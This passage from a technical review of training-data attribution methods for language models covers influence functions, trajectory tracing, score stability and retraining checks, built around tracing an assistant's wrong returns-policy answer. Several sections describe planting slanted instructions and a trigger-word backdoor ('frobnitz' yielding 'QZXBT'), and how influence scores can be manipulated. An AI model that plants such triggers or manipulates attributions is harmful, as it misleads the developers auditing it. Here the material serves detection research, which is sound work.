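Damping of $\lambda = 0.01$ hardly affects a direction with a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, it reduces the factor that multiplies a push from 10,000 to about 99. Damping therefore mainly suppresses movement in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain, and a rare behaviour may depend on those directions. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, because the training run does not determine the right value.

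The next error, also seen in the worked example, is treating a full removal as a small change. It matters more for groups than for single examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tests MAGIC, which avoids most of the other errors described here. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of retraining was 0.91 after removing a random 1% of the data and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a small fine-tuned language model, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

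Even the damped matrix is far too large to store for a language model, so tools approximate it further. EK-FAC, for instance, ignores interactions between layers. Other tools estimate the movement iteratively and stop early, which can act like extra damping.

Finally, a developer who wants to reuse gradients for later faults has to compress them, because a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep a limited number of directions and store only a plus or minus sign for each, with one shared scale for each module of the network. This reduces a gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. When they retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the compressed scores predicted the results about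 as well as uncompressed scores from K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, while using less than a four-hundredth of the full storage.

Retraining models of 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues compared their rankings with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. That comparison only measures the error from compression. A compressed version that matches EK-FAC perfectly also repeats any errors EK-FAC makes in predicting the effect of retraining. On GPT-2, the versions that agreed better with EK-FAC generally predicted the effect of retraining better, but this is evidence from one small model.

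### The dispute over fragility

In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. The agreement was often poor, and it varied with the network's width and depth, the method of inverting the curvature, the query, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates for neural networks are often "fragile" and "erroneous". Epifano and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the procedures for checking the scores may have caused the apparent fragility.

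By then Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had split the disagreement into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which works like a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of training for longer, like the rise from 3 to 4 in the example above.
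- The linearisation error comes from extrapolating from a tiny change in weight.
- The solver error comes from inverting the curvature only approximately.

They trained each network on all its data. In each of 20 repeats, they then deleted a different random example and measured how much each part contributed to the difference in the network's outputs. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the disagreement, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for a two-layer language model, which they had trained only briefly because it soon began to overfit. Like Basu and colleagues, they found that stronger weight decay improved agreement, but they saw no strong relationship between agreement and depth.

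Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at which training stopped and $h(\theta,x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, the proximal response to removing $z$ is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

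The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions on its training data. Each $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, and for the usual losses, minimising it amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the original labels. The middle term favours a higher loss on the removed example, and the last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

With the four numbers, no damping and a fully trained model, the proximal response to removing the 10 is a prediction of 2, the same as in retraining. If training stopped when the prediction was 3, the response is 0.67, which is lower than any label in the data. This happens because the proximal response uses the model's own prediction of 3 as the target instead of the labels, and removing the 10 then pushes the prediction below 3.

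Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes for five networks that recognise handwritten digits. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
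| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, any correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. These results show no sign that the scores predict the effect of retraining from scratch. The scores match the proximal response much better, although the correlation for LeNet is not impressive.

The proximal response seems a reasonable target for deciding which transcripts to read. Bae and colleagues show that it can pick out mislabelled examples. They also argue that the leave-one-out effect is a flawed standard when training stopped early, because it includes the effect of extra training. But the company wants to know how often its next assistant will say "60 days". The proximal response describes a model whose other predictions stay as close as possible to the present ones, and retraining doesn't impose that constraint. The response also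 depends on the damping, so two tools with different settings can both be accurate and still give different scores. The proximal response is more relevant if the company plans to adjust the deployed model slightly instead of retraining it.

Later researchers have largely accepted this interpretation. Grosse and colleagues treat their scores for large language models as approximations of the proximal response. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the interpretation as an answer to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

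### Influence that fades during training

Schioppa and colleagues asked which step in the reasoning behind influence scores actually fails. They identified five doubtful assumptions and found ways around all but the last:

| Assumption | Why it is doubtful | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a single minimum | Neural networks have many solutions | Consider only the solution nearest to the current parameters |
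| The Hessian has a usable inverse | Many directions are almost flat | Keep only the directions with the strongest curvature |
| The path of training does not matter | Retraining may never reach the nearby solution | Follow the path step by step |
| The effects of separate steps add up, as in TracIn | A change at one step alters all the later ones | Include this knock-on effect |
| A small change in the data has a proportionately small effect on the final model | Differences between runs grow as training continues | None, except to limit the number of steps |

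They proved an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can move when they differ only by a small change $\varepsilon$ in the weight of some examples. For plain gradient descent, it is

$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon}-\theta_0\rVert \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

$S$ is the sum of the learning rates, which set the size of each training step. $C$ reflects how strongly the reweighted examples affect the parameters, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. Because the upper limit is exponential, the runs could separate very quickly. An upper limit can be far larger than the actual distance, so the researchers also continued training BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, with extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the runs grew exponentially for both models.

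Researchers computed influence scores at a checkpoint, then slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training. For BERT, the scores predicted the resulting changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation then quickly fell to around zero and stayed there. For ResNet, the correlation was never high and declined steadily. Run-to-run variation cannot explain the decline, because the researchers kept the data order and all other random choices the same.

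Influence scores that predict the effect of only a small amount of training may still be enough for a short repair. For each wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that supported it most, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. In another version, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, without changing the labels. As a baseline, they relabelled random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On BERT, which classified texts as positive or negative, both versions clearly beat the baseline. On ResNet, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on opposing examples did not work there, since only 54% of them had the correct label for the query.

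Most of the original labels were right, so the relabelling usually taught the model something false about the training examples to fix one prediction. The experiment therefore shows that influential examples are effective for steering a model, but not that they caused the error. The company is in a better position because it can change "60 days" to "30 days" in the old transcripts and briefly fine-tune the assistant on accurate text. But if it leaves the original transcripts in the main dataset, the next model will learn the old limit again. Schioppa and colleagues checked whether 50 unrelated test predictions stayed the same, but not whether a correction carries over to similar inputs. The company needs it to carry over because customers can trigger the fault with many different wordings.

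### When the developer has only the finished model

Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained, and have its final parameters but no checkpoints or training code. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that a developer in this situation cannot measure what an example contributed to training, only how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their standard for sensitivity is the difference between the results of training the model further with the example and without it. Taking the difference removes the effect of training for longer, and averaging over many random data orders reduces the effect of chance.

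Contribution and sensitivity can be very different. A model may have learned an old transcript so thoroughly that the transcript's gradient is now close to zero. Including it in further training or leaving it out would then make little difference at first, even if the model originally learned the 60-day limit from it.

Wei and colleagues show that many gradient methods can be derived as approximations of further training, including those designed to approximate retraining. They tested eight methods on tabular data, images and text, repeating the further training with 100 random data orders. Multiplying the example's gradient by the query gradient gave some of the best results at first, but the scores matched the measured effects less well as further training went on. Most methods that use curvature were steadier but never matched the effects as closely as this method did at its best. Agreement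 was considerably lower for images and text than for tabular data. The researchers say that the results "leave something to be desired" and call for better methods. For a company with only the final parameters, the scores are therefore a weak basis for predicting the effects of even a short fine-tuning run, let alone those of training a new model.

Deployed models have also usually gone through several stages of training, but the influence formula assumes one average loss over one dataset. After fine-tuning, a model may no longer be near a minimum of its pretraining loss. Researchers often avoid this problem by treating the pretrained model as a fixed starting point and scoring only the fine-tuning data, as in the language-model experiment in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. This works for the returns fault if the old transcripts are in the fine-tuning data, but it cannot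 trace anything to an earlier stage.

Lee and colleagues give an example of what such scores can miss. They pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both a matched arithmetic stage of 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Within short windows of the arithmetic stage, the scores predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly for both models. But they covered only the data in those windows, so they did not measure the large effect of the pretraining data.

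Reinforcement learning, which often comes last, is harder still. The model writes its own answers, a reward rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the developer removes one prompt, the model changes slightly, so it writes different answers later and trains on those. The developer therefore can't remove one example and hold the rest of the dataset constant. The fault may also lie in the reward, which a ranking of prompts would not reveal directly. Preference pairs, like those behind Olmo's change in refusals, are easier to handle if the developer collected both responses before training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow a training run, but leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

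### Following the training run

A developer who has kept good records can avoid several of these problems by tracing an example's effect through the run. Suppose the model trained on example $z$ at step $s$ of a run that lasted $T$ steps. For plain gradient descent, the predicted effect of leaving $z$ out of that one update is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

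where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the curvature at step $t$. The two gradients play the same roles as in the influence formula, and the product between them describes what later training did to the example's push. In a direction where the loss curves gently upwards, each factor is slightly less than 1, so the push gradually fades. Where the loss curves downwards, each factor is more than 1 and the push grows. TracIn leaves this product out. The full calculation involves no inverse.

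MAGIC does this kind of calculation for the exact updates made during training, with any optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). It starts with the query gradient at the end of the run and works backwards. At each step, it restores the model's state and records how changing each example's weight would have affected the result.

MAGIC still extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, as the classical formula does, so its high accuracy on short runs suggests that this extrapolation was not the main reason for the poor results that Basu and colleagues found. The small linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues found suggest this too. MAGIC's results are harder to reconcile with those of Schioppa and colleagues, who say that it is wrong to judge influence methods by retraining from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC that way on an image classifier, and their predictions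 were very accurate. One difference is that Schioppa and colleagues computed their scores at the start of a stretch of training and used them to predict its later effects, while MAGIC uses the training steps that actually followed.

A score can also differ from the effect of retraining when training is not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires smooth training, where doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then omit the influence of the data used in those steps.

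Long runs remain a problem for MAGIC. In Lee and colleagues' full run, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. This compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, which is too large for the number formats normally used in training, and about 45% of the text blocks had no finite score. In the short windows where MAGIC was accurate, multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint predicted almost nothing about the effects of the same removals. Tracing influence through the training steps is therefore worthwhile, but so far only over short windows.

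The compute required depends mainly on the number of queries. Ilyas and Engstrom put it at three to five times that of training for each query, while *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* estimates only a single training run. With one query, MAGIC was much faster than TRAK and EK-FAC on Ilyas and Engstrom's image classifier, but the compute those two methods need hardly rises as queries are added. The company can limit the compute by averaging its fifty faulty answers into one query, since one backward pass can handle any weighted combination. Scoring many answers separately takes a lot of compute, and shortcuts lose a lot of accuracy. When the researchers used 50 passes to cover 500 queries on a small language model, the best shortcut reached an LDS of 0.39, compared with more than 0.99 for a full pass per query.

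Cheaper methods for following a run usually assume plain gradient descent. Developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each parameter. An example can therefore affect later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a method that takes this into account. They tested it by leaving an example out of one update, completing the run and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlations for their two language models, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried, were:

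| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helps a great deal, but a correlation of 0.28 is still poor. In tests on small image classifiers, the predictions were better for examples used near the end of training, because errors had fewer steps to build up. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the same kind of classifier, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a developer might use them to set aside the least reliable scores. The main weakness of the tests is that they leave an example out of only one update,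 whereas a company that deletes a transcript removes it from every pass through the data and usually deletes many others with it.

All these methods depend on records that a developer has to keep from the start: the initial checkpoint, the order of the data, the optimiser settings and enough saved states to reconstruct the run. If the company did the fine-tuning itself and kept these records, it can predict the effect of retraining much better than it could from the final parameters alone.

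### Scores from someone with a stake in them

The errors described so far are accidental, but some people have a reason to distort the scores. A data supplier, for instance, may earn more if its examples seem valuable, or may want to avoid blame for a fault. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that the party training a model can distort the scores, at least with simple classifiers. Without tampering with the data or the score calculation, the manipulator trained a slightly different model for which a chosen example had the highest influence score. Depending on the dataset, this worked for 64% to 88% of the examples they tried and reduced accuracy by no more than three percentage points. They also proved that some examples have scores that nobody can manipulate in this way, whatever the model.

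Yadav and colleagues worked with logistic regression and did not test what a supplier could achieve by altering the data alone, so it is unclear how easily someone could do the same to a large language model. Still, a normal accuracy test would not expose this kind of tampering. If a vendor supplies both the assistant and a report concluding that the vendor's own transcripts are not to blame, the company should not treat the report as independent evidence. It could instead train a model itself and compute the scores on that, or retrain without the vendor's transcripts and check whether the assistant still says "60 days".

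## Whether the same examples are flagged when the run or the method changes

Even when nobody tampers with the scores, a company that fine-tunes its assistant twice on the same transcripts can get two different lists of flagged transcripts, and a second attribution method may give a third. How much this matters depends on what the company wants to know.

### Explaining the current model and predicting the next one

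If the company wants to explain why its deployed assistant says "60 days", only the training run that produced that assistant matters. An old transcript may have had a large effect in that run because it came up at a sensitive point in training. That effect on the deployed model is real, even if the same transcript would have had little effect in another run. MAGIC is designed for this kind of question.

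Fixing the training data means training a new model, so the fix will help only if its effect recurs across training runs. Suppose the deployed assistant would have given the wrong limit 3 percentage points less often without a certain transcript, but the average effect over many runs is only 0.1 points. Although that transcript is a good explanation of the current fault, it is a poor target for a fix.

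The company can narrow this gap by reusing the old starting parameters and data order. Deleting a transcript from the file moves every later transcript up a place and changes the batches, so keeping the transcript in place with a weight of zero is better. This only works until the company switches to a new base model or a new set of transcripts.

### How often one example's effect stands out from the noise

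Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat influence scores and leave-one-out effects as distributions instead of single numbers. In this view, a training set can produce a range of models, and each run yields one of them. Removing an example shifts that range, but the shift is easy to detect only if it is large compared with the differences between runs.

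To measure the effect of every training image on every test image, they had to use very small datasets. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and another had 500 photographs from ten classes. For each training image, they compared models trained with it and models trained without it, using ten random seeds and the last five checkpoints of each run. In some experiments the seed changed the starting parameters, and in others only the order of the data. They then tested whether each effect differed from zero. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large effect. These are some of the averages:

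| Model | Training images | What varied between runs | Mean p-value of the true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 150 digits | Data order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer network | 150 digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 |
| Three-layer network | 150 digits | Starting parameters | 0.370 |
| Vision transformer | 150 digits | Data order | 0.786 |
| Two-layer network | 500 photographs | Starting parameters | 0.692 |
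| Two-layer network | 60,000 digits | Starting parameters | 0.761 |

Only the first setting gave consistent effects for nearly all pairs of training and test images. In the other experiments with simple networks, usually only a minority of pairs had consistent effects, and with the vision transformer practically none did. The transformer result is the most worrying for the company, because the researchers fine-tuned a small set of parameters added to a pretrained model, which is also a common way to adapt a language model.

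The average p-values are a better guide to which settings are noisy than to the exact share of real effects. If no image had any effect, an ordinary test would give p-values that average 0.5, but several of these averages are well above that. One likely reason is that the test compares each run that includes an image with every run that leaves it out, even when the seeds differ, so differences between seeds count as noise. Comparing only runs with the same seed would probably detect more effects.

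Scores from influence functions and simple products of gradients varied between runs about as much as the true effects did. The cosine similarity of gradients, which ignores their size, was much steadier. When the two-layer network was trained on 150 digits from different starting parameters, the mean p-value for cosine similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident, since a score shouldn't be steadier than the effect it is meant to predict.

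Averaging scores over runs makes the list of flagged examples more repeatable. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the images and searched for them using scores from one model at a time, the share they found varied widely from model to model. Averaging removed this variation. But the average scores did not correlate with the average true effects. For the pairs with little noise, the correlation was better but still weak.

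They advise trusting a score only if the training example affects the query consistently across runs, and not using attribution at all if no such examples exist. Checking this properly takes repeated retraining. A first step that takes less computation is to calculate the scores on several fine-tuned models and see how much they vary, because the spread of most methods' scores matched the spread of the true effects fairly well. This can show the company which scores to distrust, but a steady score may still be wrong.

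All of this concerns single examples. The company's old transcripts push the assistant in the same direction, so their combined effect should be easier to detect than the effect of any one transcript. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports that grouping made scores modestly more repeatable in models that make predictions from tables of data. For influence functions, its measure of stability across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for single training tasks and 0.91 for groups of tasks generated in the same way. For TRAK, it rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The difference between single items and groups was greater in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models.

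### Predicting the spread as well as the average

If each dataset produces a range of models, the company may want to know how a fix would change the whole range. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting exactly that. Let $X$ be a measurement, such as the query loss, on a model trained with all the data, and $Y$ the same measurement on a model trained without some example. Both vary from run to run. The example's influence can then mean several things:

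- the change in the average, $\mathbb{E}(Y)-\mathbb{E}(X)$
- the change in the variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$
- the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one would have to move to turn it into the other

To approximate a sample of retrained models without retraining, the developer trains several models on the full data, computes the predicted shift for each, and adds it to that model. In a test on a small network that predicts concrete strength, this sample was closer to the actual retrained models than the original models were.

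Which example is most influential can depend on how the developer defines influence. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. This matters to a company that trains and ships a single model, because an average failure rate of 5% is less reassuring if some runs give 1% and others 15%.

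Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer an explanation for the poor match between influence scores and retraining that Basu and colleagues found. They write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of results so little that it takes many training runs to detect, so even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate poorly with the results of a few runs.

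In theory, under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks in a suitable way, following an example's effect through a long training run gives the same answer as the influence function, apart from movements in flat directions. The loss can have more than one minimum, but training has to settle at one of them. A short fine-tuning run may stop long before that. Noise is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the scores Nguyen and colleagues tested matched retraining only weakly even where there was little noise. Approximation errors in the scores probably account for some of the rest.

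### Influence as a hypothesis test

Suppose deleting one suspect example raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. Both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1% on average. A company that will retrain only once should prefer the first, because the second will most likely do nothing. But a company that trains ten models and ships the best has a 65% chance of getting the 1% gain at least once, so it may prefer the second. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use this example in *F-INE* to show that no single ranking suits every purpose when training is random.

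They define influence by how easily someone could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given set of examples. The null hypothesis is that the model trained on everything, and the alternative is that it trained without the set. A test can make two kinds of error. It can conclude that the set was missing when it was there, with probability $\alpha$, or fail to notice that it was missing, with probability $\beta$. A stricter test lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$, and the curve of possible combinations describes the set's influence. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, the whole curve reduces to one number:

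$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\mu$ is the difference between the two averages in those units. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test detects a missing set 26% of the time if $\mu$ is 1 and 91% of the time if $\mu$ is 3. The sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the effect.

Panda and colleagues prove that the curve approaches this simple form when training consists of very many similar steps, which would restore a single ranking. However, the proof assumes that each step contributes very little. A gain that appears in one run out of ten does not follow a bell curve, so $\mu$ would not be enough to choose between the two deletions above.

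Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrained models. The f-INE algorithm estimates it during one training run instead:

1. At each checkpoint, draw two random batches that leave out the suspect set, then add the set to one of them.
2. Multiply the gradients of the examples in each batch by the query gradient and take the average.
3. Subtract the corresponding value from a second model trained alongside the first, which removes trends that arise simply because training is progressing.
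4. At the end, try different cut-offs for separating the values with the set from the values without it. Work out $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ for each, and keep the $\mu$ that is furthest from zero.

This method needs far less computation than retraining, but it differs from the definition in two ways. The model trains on the suspect set throughout, so even the values "without" the set come from a model trained on it. The variation also comes from different checkpoints of one run rather than from separate runs, so experiments are needed to check whether the scores would be similar in another run.

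Panda and colleagues measured how much the selected examples overlap across runs. The overlap between two runs, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 transcripts share 50, they contain 150 different transcripts, so the overlap is 0.33. They averaged the overlap over all pairs of runs to get a consistency score between 0 and 1.

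Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all had low consistency on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, while f-INE was much more consistent. In one comparison, two runs differed only in the order of the training data, with two images of the same digit swapped. The three older methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

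The choice of queries can have a similar effect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights to 75 features and repeated the analysis with different samples of 2,000 prompts. The overall pattern of weights was fairly stable, but the overlap between samples in the five features with the largest weights ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. The company should therefore recompute its list with a second set of faulty answers before relying on the top few entries.

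Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden, or about abortion, to a clean fine-tuning dataset. Negative answers to the test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. They then ranked the training data by influence on these answers, using three training runs and 100 checkpoints from each. For Biden, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

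The f-INE scores also varied less between runs than the LESS scores. Their standard deviation, divided by their average size, was 64% lower across the whole dataset. Part of this gap may come from the measure itself. Dividing by the average exaggerates the variation of scores close to zero, which f-INE rarely gives because it always keeps the most extreme $\mu$.

This is a real improvement, but not enough for automatic deletion. A company that removed the top-scoring 20% of its data could still leave nearly 40% of the planted instructions in place. The test also used only ten questions per topic and three runs. More consistent scores are not always more accurate, either. In a search for mislabelled digits, f-INE did only 0.05% better than TracIn, although it was much more consistent in the other digit experiment.

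### How many retrained models a comparison needs

Eventually the company has to retrain and see whether the fault has become rarer. Suppose its fix lowers the assistant's failure rate by 2 percentage points on average, and the failure rates of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company trains one model with the fix and one without, the difference between their failure rates has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The fixed model then has a 24% chance of looking worse, even though the fix works. A useless fix would also have a 24% chance of appearing to lower the failure rate by 2 points or more.

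The remedy is to train several models on each version of the data and compare the averages. If $\delta$ is the true improvement and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs, the number of models needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Here $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are equal, so the company needs about 16 models with the fix and 16 without. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The company can treat any difference above 1.39 points as real, and if the true improvement is 2 points, the measured difference will exceed that threshold about four times out of five.

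Larger improvements take far fewer models to detect. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 63 models for each version, while a 4-point improvement takes about four, or a few more because the formula underestimates the number needed when it is this small. This is another reason to test a change to all the old transcripts together instead of one at a time. It may be practical to do 32 short fine-tuning runs to check a returns policy, but not to repeat pretraining that many times.

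Some of the variation may come from the test rather than from training. If each model gets a fresh sample of 500 questions and the failure rate is about 10%, the choice of questions alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Adding questions would reduce this variation and takes far fewer resources than training more models.

The company can also train its models in matched pairs, where both models have the same starting parameters and data order but train on different versions of the data. If the failure rates within pairs have a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives about four pairs instead of 16 models of each kind, and again a few more would be sensible. The pairs should use several seeds, since the company wants to know whether the fix works in general.

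Real variation can be much larger than 2 points. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters to give the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". Some of the answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward early in training. The final models from three runs with identical settings gave the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation, the company would need about 16 models for each version to detect even a 30-point improvement if it compared unmatched runs.

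In an earlier, similar experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the answers that had earned the bonus. With three seeds, the behaviour became less common by 35, 15 and 30 points. Removing the same number of other answers at random made no difference with any seed. Three seeds are enough to make the contrast convincing because the effect is large and each comparison has a control. A company can copy this design by retraining twice per seed, once without the flagged transcripts and once without an equal number of random ones.

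### Whether agreement between methods is a good sign

Since retraining takes so much compute, developers may want to run several attribution methods instead and trust the transcripts that they all flag. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents each time. The methods fall into four families, which compare documents by their gradients, by the model's internal states, by embeddings from a separate model (lists of numbers that reflect a text's meaning), or by the words they share.

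Rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods and very little between families. The correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern was similar across models and datasets, so it is probably not specific to one setup. Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because the methods respond to different features of a document. Keyword methods often matched documents that shared a prompt template, while gradients and embeddings often matched documents with a similar structure or type of answer. For the returns assistant, a keyword method might favour transcripts with the same opening script, while a gradient method might favour those that end by stating a time limit.

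The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for pairings of keyword methods with text embeddings.

In Schoenegger and Roth's test, simple gradient similarity and a version corrected for curvature predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no correlation. This is probably because the two methods give similar rankings for some queries and opposite ones for others, and the test learns, for each query, whether to follow the first method's order or reverse it. Schoenegger and Roth suggest instead that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking, but this is impossible for random pairs, since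 agreement on 75% of them means a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.5. Opposite rankings matter to a developer because they swap the documents to delete with the documents to keep.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the flagged documents, so their results cannot show which family is right, or whether methods that agree are right. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, influence functions and products of gradients agreed closely, but neither predicted the effects of retraining. The two methods use much of the same information, so they can easily share the same errors.

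Nautiyal's experiment shows how such a shared mistake can arise. Three attribution methods ranked the answers from training by their influence on the nonsense word. About 40% of the answers at the top of each list had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. Nautiyal also ranked the answers by gradient size alone, without reference to the nonsense word. This did about as well, and in two of the three runs it matched or beat the best of the three methods. Without this comparison, most developers would be persuaded by three methods that agreed and all did far better than chance.

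Many training steps had no effect on the model because all the answers to each prompt had earned the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with bonus answers tended to have larger gradients. All the methods were detecting which steps had changed the model rather than which answers had taught it the word. They could not distinguish between answers within a step, because the test used one combined gradient for all the answers in each step. Among the steps that changed the model, every method performed close to chance.

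When Nautiyal scored answers separately, using new ones written by the partly trained models, the results changed from run to run. After a correction for how fluent the answers were, the scores matched the behaviour no better than chance in the first run but clearly better than chance in the other two. Gradient size alone matched it well in the first and third runs and poorly in the second. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, the corrected scores matched the behaviour only about as well as chance, although the model had not changed. Nautiyal tested one small model and one planted word, so other faults may be easier or harder to trace.

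Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are unlikely to share a mistake. If a gradient method and a keyword search both flag transcripts from before the policy change, that is better evidence than agreement between two gradient methods. The company can also compute a ranking that ignores the returns fault, based only on gradient size or transcript length. If this ranking flags the same transcripts, the agreement is weak evidence of what caused the fault. If the methods disagree, the company should not choose the list it prefers. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could do this, for example to clear a favoured data source of blame.

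## Measuring accuracy by retraining on many subsets

Comparing attribution methods with one another cannot show which list of flagged transcripts is right, so researchers compare the scores with the results of retraining. They usually report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the scores predict what happens when part of the training data is missing. Park and colleagues introduced the LDS alongside TRAK because they found judging the top-ranked examples by eye subjective and thought success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, might depend too much on the details of that task.

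### From random subsets to a rank correlation

Park and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half of the examples.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their results on each query. This takes 500 models.
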